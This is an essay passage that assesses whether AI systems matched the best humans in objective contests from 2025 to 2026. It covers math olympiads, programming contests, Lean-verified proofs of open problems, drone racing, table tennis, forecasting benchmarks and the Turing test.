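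The bet was easier to win than the thesis is to satisfy, because about one contestant in twelve gets a gold medal, while the thesis requires AI to match the best contestant. Five people scored 42 in 2025, so AI was still behind. It caught up in Shanghai in July 2026, when Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, each reported a perfect score. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the organisers gave companies the problems only after the students had finished and required their answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human intervention and the organisers graded the answers. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes Xiaohongshu's result as the first perfect score by an AI.

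Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, then gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points. His test is weaker evidence because the organisers weren't involved and the problems were already public, but the conclusion that AI matched the best humans doesn't depend on it.

### How much an Olympiad score reveals

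*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad were mostly uninformative because of bad luck with the problems. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the six problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had five easy or medium problems and one that Chen classed as "brutal", a rating he had given only two other problems since 2000.

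A system that could solve every problem rated up to 25 and nothing harder would have scored 35 points, as would one that could solve everything rated up to 45. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national Olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The 2025 score therefore couldn't show whether AI had become better at hard problems, or even whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

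Epoch AI also read the proofs. The third problem, the hardest the models solved, gives a divisibility condition that holds for all positive whole numbers, and anyone who starts by substituting prime numbers can solve it. The first was the easiest for people, who can see that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models proved the same step with paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they lacked the spatial intuition. However, Epoch AI credited the models with reliability, because none of the five proofs had a logical gap even though each model could submit only one answer per problem and no program could check proofs in ordinary language.

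The argument was sound for 2025, but a perfect score requires solving the hardest problem, however difficult it is rated. The 2026 exam wasn't obviously easy for people either, since about 1.1% of contestants got full marks, compared with 0.8% the year before. The exam now can't measure how much harder a problem the systems could have solved, and however much they improve, they can only tie with a student who scores 42.

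### Programming contests

Programming contests need no human marker. Contestants send their programs to the organisers' computer, which runs each one on hidden test cases and accepts it if it gives the right outputs quickly enough. In heuristic contests, where no perfect solution is within reach, the computer scores how good each solution is.

The first AI win over the best humans came at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025. University teams of three had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11, and OpenAI solved all 12. In statements collected by Willison (2025), OpenAI's researchers said that they had used GPT-5 and an experimental model, that they had trained neither for the contest, and that the models could run code but had no internet access. OpenAI solved 11 problems on the first submission and the remaining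 one on the ninth. Under ICPC rules, the eight rejected submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to a team's time, but penalties only break ties between teams that solved the same number of problems.

Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's model started ten minutes after the students and solved 10 problems, fewer than the best team.

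OpenAI said that an official ICPC judge evaluated its submissions alongside the students', according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). A commenter on a Codeforces blog post by jonathanirvings was still suspicious, writing that Google had competed in something close to a copy of the contest, while OpenAI had a special test environment with fewer restrictions. If the only difference was computing power, it wouldn't matter much here, since contests between people treat calculation as skill. But restrictions on what a contestant may run or look up are part of the rules. The official grading therefore established whether the programs were correct, but left some doubt about whether the conditions were equal.

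A human, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, still won the heuristic division of that year's AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. He overtook an OpenAI model that had led for most of the ten hours. The model came second, ahead of the other 11 people. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the algorithmic division, where programs have to compute exact answers.

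In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, which arguably put it outside the thesis, but Psyho said the system "completely demolished human competitors". He guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. In the algorithmic division, the system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it tried two of the problems repeatedly in the first two hours without success. It solved one after about three hours and the other later. OpenAI sponsored the event, and the match was an exhibition, but AtCoder's organisers ran it and the system had no internet access.

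The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, gives the clearest sequence of results over time. OpenAI's system finished in the 49th percentile in 2024 and would have placed sixth among 330 contestants in 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a version of the Nemotron language model scored 535.4 points out of 600 on the 2026 contest, held in Tashkent in August. A gold medal required 361.12 points, and the top human score was 498.27, which *Китай спечели 3 златни и 1 сребърен медал на олимпиадата по информатика* (24 Chasa, 2026) confirms. The developers applied the students' limits on time, internet access and submissions, and reported the model's score themselves.

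| Contest | Time | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 10 hours | Second place | First place |
| IOI, 2025 | Two 5-hour days | Sixth place | First place |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | 5 hours | 12 problems | 11 problems |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | Two days | First place | Second place |
| AtCoder algorithmic final, 2026 | 7 hours | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
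| IOI, 2026 | Two 5-hour days | 535.4 points | 498.27 points |

The ICPC has no 2026 result yet. Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* reported that the next World Finals were planned for Dubai in November, but the ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027.

Ginsburg also reports that a much smaller Nemotron model scored 130 on the 2025 IOI problems before special training and 291 after it. A procedure called GenCorrect, in which the model writes many solutions, evaluates them and revises them using the feedback, then raised the score to 468. This work during the contest added 177 points, slightly more than the 161 from training. The larger model's developers trained it at this stage on machine-generated examples of reasoning, without reinforcement learning, and relied on the same kind of procedure to improve its results.

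The training set had 22,000 problems, close to the 18,250 that a student would solve at five a day for ten years. Training therefore did not require vastly more different contest problems than a person could solve. The comparison leaves out everything the model had read in pretraining, and a model can work through each problem many times.

### How Lean checks a proof

Unlike olympiad and contest problems, research problems in mathematics have no known solutions, but a proof checker can still determine whether a proposed proof is valid. The most widely used checker is Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write out mathematics in full detail.

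Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user first has to define "even", for instance by saying that $n$ is even if $n = 2k$ for some whole number $k$. The proof starts from two even numbers, $a = 2k$ and $b = 2m$, and goes on to

$$a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m)$$

Lean accepts each step of a proof only if a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem justifies it. This check is as objective as checkmate, because anyone who runs Lean on the same file gets the same result.

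The checker can't detect whether a definition matches what the user meant. If the definition had said $n = 4k$ by mistake, Lean would accept the same proof with 4 in place of 2. The theorem would be true, but it would be about multiples of four. People therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one and check for unproved assumptions. Both tasks are quick compared with checking the proof itself.

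### Open problems solved in autumn 2026

The first famous result of that autumn concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an external force such as stirring. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the answer is no if a force acts on the fluid, because some smooth starting flow, under some smooth force, breaks down after a finite time.

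Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, explains that the proof used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in recent years. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computation, or some $90,000 for each of the proof's 166 pages. Aaronson thought nobody had yet read and understood the whole proof, though an OpenAI model had verified the result in Lean. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were also working on the problem at the time, and Buckmaster's account of their part in the result differs substantially from OpenAI's. The case without external force was still open in mid-September. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

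The other two results concern prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for complex numbers $s$ with a real part above 1 is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to all other values of $s$ except 1. Apart from some well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, the points where it equals zero control how irregularly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that these points all have a real part of exactly ½. If true, it tightly limits that irregularity. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and under the hypothesis the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

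On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says only that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see this proved in his lifetime. He said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof relied on many ideas people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine.

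Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later, together with a generalised version for a wider family of functions. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the checkers compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the formal statement matched Riemann's and that the proof used no extra assumptions, and ran the argument through several independently written programs. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

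Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof, which he and Claude worked on for about six weeks. In the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he directed an attempt to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and found the right analogous situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, praised the result and credited Alpöge's guidance.

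These were the best known of many results. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, a release mathematicians now call "The Drop".

### Beyond what the thesis predicted

These proofs are hard to fit to the thesis mainly because a system can't practice the Riemann hypothesis the way AlphaZero practiced chess. There is only one Riemann hypothesis, and endless attempts at it during training wouldn't have helped, since a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. The models had to develop their skill on other mathematics, where some attempts succeed, and then apply it to these proofs.

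One could instead define the contest as proving theorems in general. Developers can hide the known proofs of thousands of theorems, have a system find its own, and check them with Lean, so there would be plenty of practice material. On that reading the thesis does cover research mathematics, but the practice material lacks the problems that matter here, the ones nobody has solved. A system could match the best mathematicians on every theorem they have proved and still fail at the problems that defeated them. It would satisfy the thesis anyway, because the thesis requires only that AI match the best human performance.

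The proofs are also weaker evidence because the thesis compares AI with people, while the Riemann proof came from a mathematician and an AI working together, and the Navier–Stokes proof started from a human approach. It is also hard to judge a success rate from announcements, because companies don't usually publish the problems their models failed to solve. In an Olympiad, someone else sets the problems and a blank answer scores zero. This worry applies least to the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that people had named it for decades as the result to watch for, so Anthropic can't be accused of seeking out an obscure problem that suited its model.

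Aaronson had concluded in September, before either of the Riemann results, that probably nobody would ever need him to prove a theorem again.

### Proofs that nobody fully understands

Reading the Riemann proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of its arguments. The number theorist Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it in that state, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). Conrad supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Maria Masullo, who spent nearly 12 years on his own proof without AI and released an incomplete draft on the same day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, was "super excited" about the result but thought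 it "slightly unsatisfying" to get it from an AI.

Mathematicians have had similar complaints before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand. But they understood their strategy completely and left only the cases to the machine, whereas the person who released the Riemann proof still does not fully understand its strategy.

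The complaint is about how much people can learn from the proof, which Lean doesn't check, rather than whether the proof is correct. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March 2026 that people prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A valid proof that nobody can follow gives them the answer without the new mathematics, at least for a while. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and researchers have begun turning the code into shorter explanations. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* put the backlog of AI-generated proofs from that autumn at thousands of pages.

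The Clay Institute's rules for its $1 million prize reflect the older standard. They require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and the institute hasn't decided whether Alpöge can have the money.

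## Sport and forecasting, where practice is slow

Sport and forecasting have objective results, but real practice takes a long time. Lean can check a proof as soon as a model has written it, whereas a robot that misses a table tennis ball has to wait for the next serve, and a forecaster who predicts an election has to wait for the votes. Real practice in sport also breaks machines. Developers therefore train robots in simulation and forecasting systems on questions about the past.

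### Training in a simulator

A drone simulator calculates where a drone will go, given its weight, the thrust of its motors and the drag of the air. Reinforcement learning works in the simulator much as it does in a video game. A network sends commands to the simulated motors and scores more for passing gates quickly, and its crashes damage no hardware. After millions of attempts, developers copy the network to a real drone.

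No simulator is perfectly accurate, and small errors matter at racing speed. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 28 metres a second. If the real motors respond a hundredth of a second later than the simulated ones, the drone starts to turn about 28 centimetres past the intended point, which can be enough to hit a gate.

The usual remedy is to randomise the physics. For each simulated flight, the program draws new values for the weight, thrust, drag and delay, and it trains the network to do well on average over all of them:

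$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\,[R(\theta, \xi)]$$

Here $\theta$ again stands for the network's weights, $\xi$ for one set of physical values, $P$ for the range they come from and $R$ for the score. If the real drone's values fall inside that range, it is one more variation on the drones the network can already fly. But the network flies more slowly, because coping with both weak and strong motors means leaving a margin for error at every gate. Developers can narrow the range by flying the real drone, recording where it departs from the simulation and building those differences into the simulator.

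Training cannot raise a motor's maximum thrust or make a sensor's data arrive sooner. A bigger battery or computer helps, but it adds weight the machine has to carry.

### Drone racing

Human drone racers steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. In 2022, Swift, a system from the University of Zurich, raced three champions and won 15 of 25 races, a result published in 2023. *MonoRace* (2026), a paper on a later drone, credits Swift as the first system to beat champion-level pilots head to head. An evenly matched system would win at least 15 of 25 races 21% of the time, so the result is better evidence that AI had caught up with the champions than that it had passed them.

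In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi with $1 million in prizes held separate events for human pilots and autonomous drones, then raced the best of each against each other. A drone from Delft University of Technology won, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI drone beats human champions for the first time*. The drone ran MonoRace, which completed two laps around 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, faster than three former world champions (Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*).

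The Delft drone had one forward-facing camera, a motion sensor and a small computer on board. One network picked out the gates in the image, another step estimated the drone's position and speed, and a control network turned that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. Because the control network never received an image, the developers could train it in a very fast, physics-only simulator. Learning to fly directly from images is harder. *SkyDreamer* (2025) notes that none of the earlier image-based systems it compares did all its computing on board or showed champion-level flight in the real world. Their developers had capped the motors' thrust in real-world flights.

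*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later experiment in which AI drones raced a human pilot in a hall where 42 cameras measured the drones' positions for the AI up to 400 times a second. The researchers delayed each AI drone's start by a random 50 to 250 milliseconds to match human reaction times, and gave the pilot, who already knew the course, two hours of practice. These precautions were sensible, but the Abu Dhabi race is a better test of the thesis because the drone there had to work out its own position.

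Self-play also works in drone racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones trained against each other in simulation and were rewarded for winning, not for flying fast. They still learned to fly fast and use racing tactics, and what they learned worked on real drones without further training. Races that mix several people and machines are less advanced, and *On Your Own* (2025) lists managing them safely among the field's open problems.

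### Table tennis, running and football

In table tennis, a robot's opponent tries to put the ball where the robot can't return it. Sony AI (2026) announced in April that its robot Ace could compete with elite and professional players. Ace is an arm with eight joints. Nine cameras locate the ball, and three separate sets of mirrors and cameras measure its spin. The total delay is 10.2 milliseconds, according to Clubic's *Sony montre que l’IA peut désormais rivaliser avec l’humain dans le réel*. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels about 20 centimetres in that time.

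Ace played its first matches under the international federation's rules, with licensed umpires (Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026)). The elite players had trained for more than ten years, recently about 20 hours a week, and the professionals played in Japan's professional league. The game counts and December results below come from SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, and the March results come from Clubic.

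| Date | Opponents | Ace's result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | Won 3 of 5 matches and 7 of 13 games |
| April 2025 | Two professionals | Lost both matches, won 1 of 7 games |
| December 2025 | Two elite players and two professionals | Beat all but one professional |
| March 2026 | Professionals | Beat three, including Miyuu Kihara |

Kihara was ranked in the women's world top 25. That is still below the best human level, but eleven months earlier Ace had lost to both professionals it played. SlashGear reports that in the first matches people won most of their points with fast topspin, while Ace's winning shots hardly differed from its ordinary ones. Sony AI's chief scientist, Peter Stone, says that by December Ace could hit as hard and with as much spin as its opponents.

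Humanoid robots are much weaker players. Twelve teams entered the first table tennis event at the World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026. A joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 2–0 in the final (Zhang, *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, 2026). The robots couldn't see the ball themselves and relied on ten cameras around the table (Global Times, *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning*, 2026).

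At the opening ceremony, one of these robots kept up a 20-shot rally with Ding. Luo Ping, who leads the Hong Kong team, told Beijing News (*对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手*, 2026) that Ding had been feeding it the ball to make the rally last, though some of her shots went wider than it was used to from training. The Peking University group developed its software on an arm that slid along a rail, then took only about ten days to move it to a humanoid.

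Robots have improved faster at running. The winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids, in April 2025, took 2 hours 40 minutes and needed three battery changes. SlashGear reports that a year later, a humanoid beat the human record of about 57 minutes.

Football robots still play mostly against each other. In June 2025, Tsinghua University's robots beat China Agricultural University's 5–3 in a three-a-side final in Beijing, playing without human control. The goal of RoboCup, the main international competition, is for robots to beat the human World Cup winners by 2050.

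### Whether a different body makes it a different contest

Because the thesis is about AI, a sporting result should count only to the extent that the machine won or lost through its decisions and control. A motorcycle would win any marathon, for example, but its speed isn't evidence of progress in AI.

The rules of a sport don't settle this, because they assume that the athletes are people. Table tennis has exact rules for the ball, the racket and the table, but none against an opponent that watches through cameras in nine places. The Standard's *AI table tennis robot can beat elite players Sony says* describes Ace as an industrial robot as big as the table. Ace obeyed the rules, but its cameras and arm gave it advantages that no player could train for. It was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't walk.

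Drone racing mostly avoids the problem because both sides fly a drone. The half-marathon is at the other extreme. A robot needs good control to stay upright for 21 kilometres, but beyond that its time depends mainly on its legs, motors and batteries.

Taken literally, Aaronson's phrase "any game or contest" includes sport. But his examples just before that were chess, Go and a mathematics competition, and he opened the talk by wondering what would happen if AI kept getting better at "various mental tasks". It seems reasonable to count a sport when both sides control similar bodies, and to ignore victories that come from a stronger motor.

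Defenders of the thesis shouldn't be able to blame every loss on the hardware, though. One check is to have a skilled person control the same robot remotely. If the person wins matches that the AI loses, the software is at fault. By this standard, drone racing counts and supports the thesis, the half-marathon doesn't count, and table tennis is a borderline case.

### How to score a forecast

A forecasting contest asks for probabilities, such as the chance that a government will fall by June. The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

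$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a merger that goes through and a 30% chance to a strike that never happens. The two scores are $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and $(0.3-0)^2 = 0.09$, so the average is 0.065. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

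If an event has a true probability of $q$, a forecast of $p$ has the expected score

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Forecasters therefore do best by reporting exactly what they believe. The last term is luck, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid, and it is usually much larger than the differences in skill. If every event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who always says 80% scores 0.01 worse per question, on average, than one who says 70%. But the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes about 340 questions for the better forecaster's average lead to reach twice its standard error.

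This makes forecasting hard to practise as well as to judge. Each event happens only once, the outcome may not be known for months, and it doesn't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Suppose a model makes eight forecasts of an event with a true probability of 10%, and the event happens. Reinforcement learning then rewards the highest forecast, which was the worst one if all eight were at or above 10%. As with undeserved wins in self-play, these mistaken rewards cancel out only over many different events.

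### Practising on the past

Developers can, however, retest a bot on a past event without it retaining the outcome, which is impossible with a person. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that they give the bot a snapshot of information from before the event, compare its forecast with the outcome, change its instructions or sources, and run the same question again as often as they like.

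Testing a bot on past events works only if it can't find out the answer. If a model's training text runs to June, it includes reports on May's elections. A bot that can search the web may also find the answer in an article with the wrong date, or in an old page that somebody has since updated. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier claims that AI had matched the best forecasters, concluded that none had been rigorous enough to rule out leaks or chance.

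One system in *AI forecasting in 2026* had a Brier score of 0.108 on two rounds of past questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments.) Its developers estimated that 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. That sounds harmless, but a bot may read many results for each question. With 20 independent results, the chance of at least one leak is

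$$1 - (1 - 0.0165)^{20} \approx 0.28$$

If every leak gave away the answer, a bot that would score 0.150 without leaks would appear to score about 0.108. Real leaks probably come in clusters and often reveal only part of the answer, so the effect should be smaller, but even a much smaller effect could account for the system's lead of 0.003.

### ForecastBench

The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, publishes rounds of 500 such questions. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half are dataset questions, which a program generates from statistics such as share prices.

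GPT-4.5 was once the best model on ForecastBench, but its Brier score of 0.101 was worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. At that time, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. Slightly earlier than that, in July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test comparing the accuracy of the best system, from the company Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. On a preliminary ranking for dataset questions alone, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

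This comparison relies on little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had an outcome by August 2026. The AI systems answered later questions, so the benchmark must adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is therefore an extrapolation and not a head-to-head contest. Superforecasters quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that if enough systems try every two weeks, one will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts among its own caveats.

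Dominus also found a problem with the market questions. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with each question, and the superforecasters had it too. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfection earns 100, repeating that price would earn 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once he allowed for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Much of the apparent skill on these questions therefore comes from the people and programs trading on the markets, so parity there is less impressive than it sounds.

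### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, now called FutureEval. Bots and ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions in the same period, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. The organisers combine the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another. To calculate the bots' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question, they divide the probability the bot team gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pro team gave it, take the natural logarithm, and multiply by 100. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 18% lower than the Pros did.

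| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 (Metaculus). The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer season, so the remaining gap could easily be chance.

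The team result makes AI look slightly better than it should, because the thesis is about the best humans, and the best Pros are better than most of their colleagues. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Individual rankings depend more on luck than team results do, but the strongest people were probably still slightly ahead. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

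Hindustan Times reports that AI bots came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, the site's open competition, that ended in September 2026. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

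AI is still clearly behind the best humans at fantasy football. Players pick a team of real footballers and score points for how they perform in real matches. In the first eight weeks of the 2026–27 season, teams run by seven chatbots averaged 499 points, according to Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026). The average human scored 502, and the top 1,000 scored about 75 more than the chatbots. Some of the top 1,000 will have been lucky, but a model built for the game also finished only 67,829th out of more than 13 million teams the season before. Jonas Sand Labakk, a former champion, thinks the models' main weakness is predicting who will play, which depends on injuries and managers' decisions.

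AI may also be worse at conditional questions, such as how a stock market would react if a certain party won. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on these about a year ago, and that experts still think top superforecasters are better. If the party loses, nobody can check the forecast, so many of these questions have no objective result.

### Exceptions or delays

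An exception to the thesis would be a contest in which AI had enough practice but stopped improving while people were still ahead. None of these contests looks like that. Ace went from losing to professionals to beating one of the world's top 25 women in under a year, and the bots' deficit against the Pros shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in little more than a year.

Whether each contest offers enough practice depends on how well something can substitute for real practice. In drone racing, the physics is the same in the simulator and the race, and if a network trained in the simulator flies a real drone well without further training, the simulator was accurate enough. Simulated laps therefore count as examples of play, and drone racing easily satisfies the examples clause. Football may qualify only later, because collisions between players make it harder to simulate.

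The rule proposed earlier was that a contest should offer $k$ times as many examples as a long human career. A dedicated forecaster might answer 300 questions a year for 20 years, or 6,000 in all. With $k = 10{,}000$, the rule requires 60 million questions. ForecastBench, at 500 questions every two weeks, would take about 4,600 years to supply them, and a hundred benchmarks of that size would take about 46 years. With $k = 1$, ForecastBench alone could supply enough questions in under six months, though some would take longer to resolve.

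Past questions add less practice than they seem to, because a model can practise safely only on events that came after its training text. If that text ends eight months ago, then at ForecastBench's rate the model has fewer than 9,000 clean questions. But a program can generate millions of dataset questions from old statistics, and a model will have memorised few of the exact figures. AI caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions first, as the examples clause would suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute offers another explanation: these questions depend on looking up data and working out how often something has happened before, and language models are very good at both.

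AI has reached near-parity on one-off events with much less practice than $k = 10{,}000$ requires, presumably thanks to pretraining. A clear win there would suggest that Aaronson's condition on examples was stricter than necessary, but by the same rule it wouldn't support the thesis.

Forecasts over many years are the best candidate for a lasting human advantage. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still helps there, but nobody has had time to test this properly, because a bot's ten-year forecasts can't be scored until the ten years have passed. Developers could instead train a model only on text from before 2016 and ask it thousands of questions about the decade that followed. But the pandemic would affect the answers to many of them, so they would provide far fewer independent examples than their number suggests.

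## Contests built to tell people from machines

Aaronson left out any contest that somebody "specifically constructed to differentiate humans from machines". This exclusion covers Turing's imitation game, a board game whose inventor wanted computers to lose, and benchmarks made of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI models. A machine as skilled as a person can still lose the imitation game. The board game and the puzzles have the same rules for people and machines, and AI has caught up on them faster than their designers expected.

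### The imitation game

In the game Turing proposed in 1950, now known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. The machine tries to mislead the judge, while the person tries to help. Aaronson thinks Turing wanted to stop sceptics from repeatedly changing what a machine must do to count as thinking. People credit each other with minds based on conversation, so they ought to say what a machine's conversation lacks.

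The game rewards resemblance to a person rather than skill. Suppose a judge asks for the product of two seven-digit numbers, and 1% of people but 90% of machines answer correctly within seconds. A judge who attributes every quick, correct answer to a machine will be right 94.5% of the time, because machines are better at arithmetic. Turing anticipated this problem. In a sample conversation in his paper, the player takes about 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong.

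To put this generally, let $h(t)$ be the probability that a person produces the conversation $t$, and $m(t)$ the probability that the machine does. If a judge sees one conversation, equally likely to come from either, the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_t \left|h(t) - m(t)\right|$$

The machine can limit the best judge to 50%, a draw, only if the sum is zero, which means the machine produces every conversation exactly as often as people do. Real judges don't know these probabilities, so a machine can do better than a draw against them.

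*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which judges talked to a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. When told to adopt a humanlike persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was chosen 73% of the time, significantly more often than the real people. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, was chosen 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. Turing had predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, and the judges were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5.

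The two baseline systems did much worse. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, got 23%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 21%. GPT-4o is far better at conversation than ELIZA, so the judges were not rewarding conversational skill.

The 73% figure also means that GPT-4.5 did not talk like an ordinary person, or the judges would have chosen it half the time. They noticed some difference and misread it, so a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Once judges learn this, the developers can change the persona and the judges can adapt again, so a pass applies only to particular judges at a particular time.

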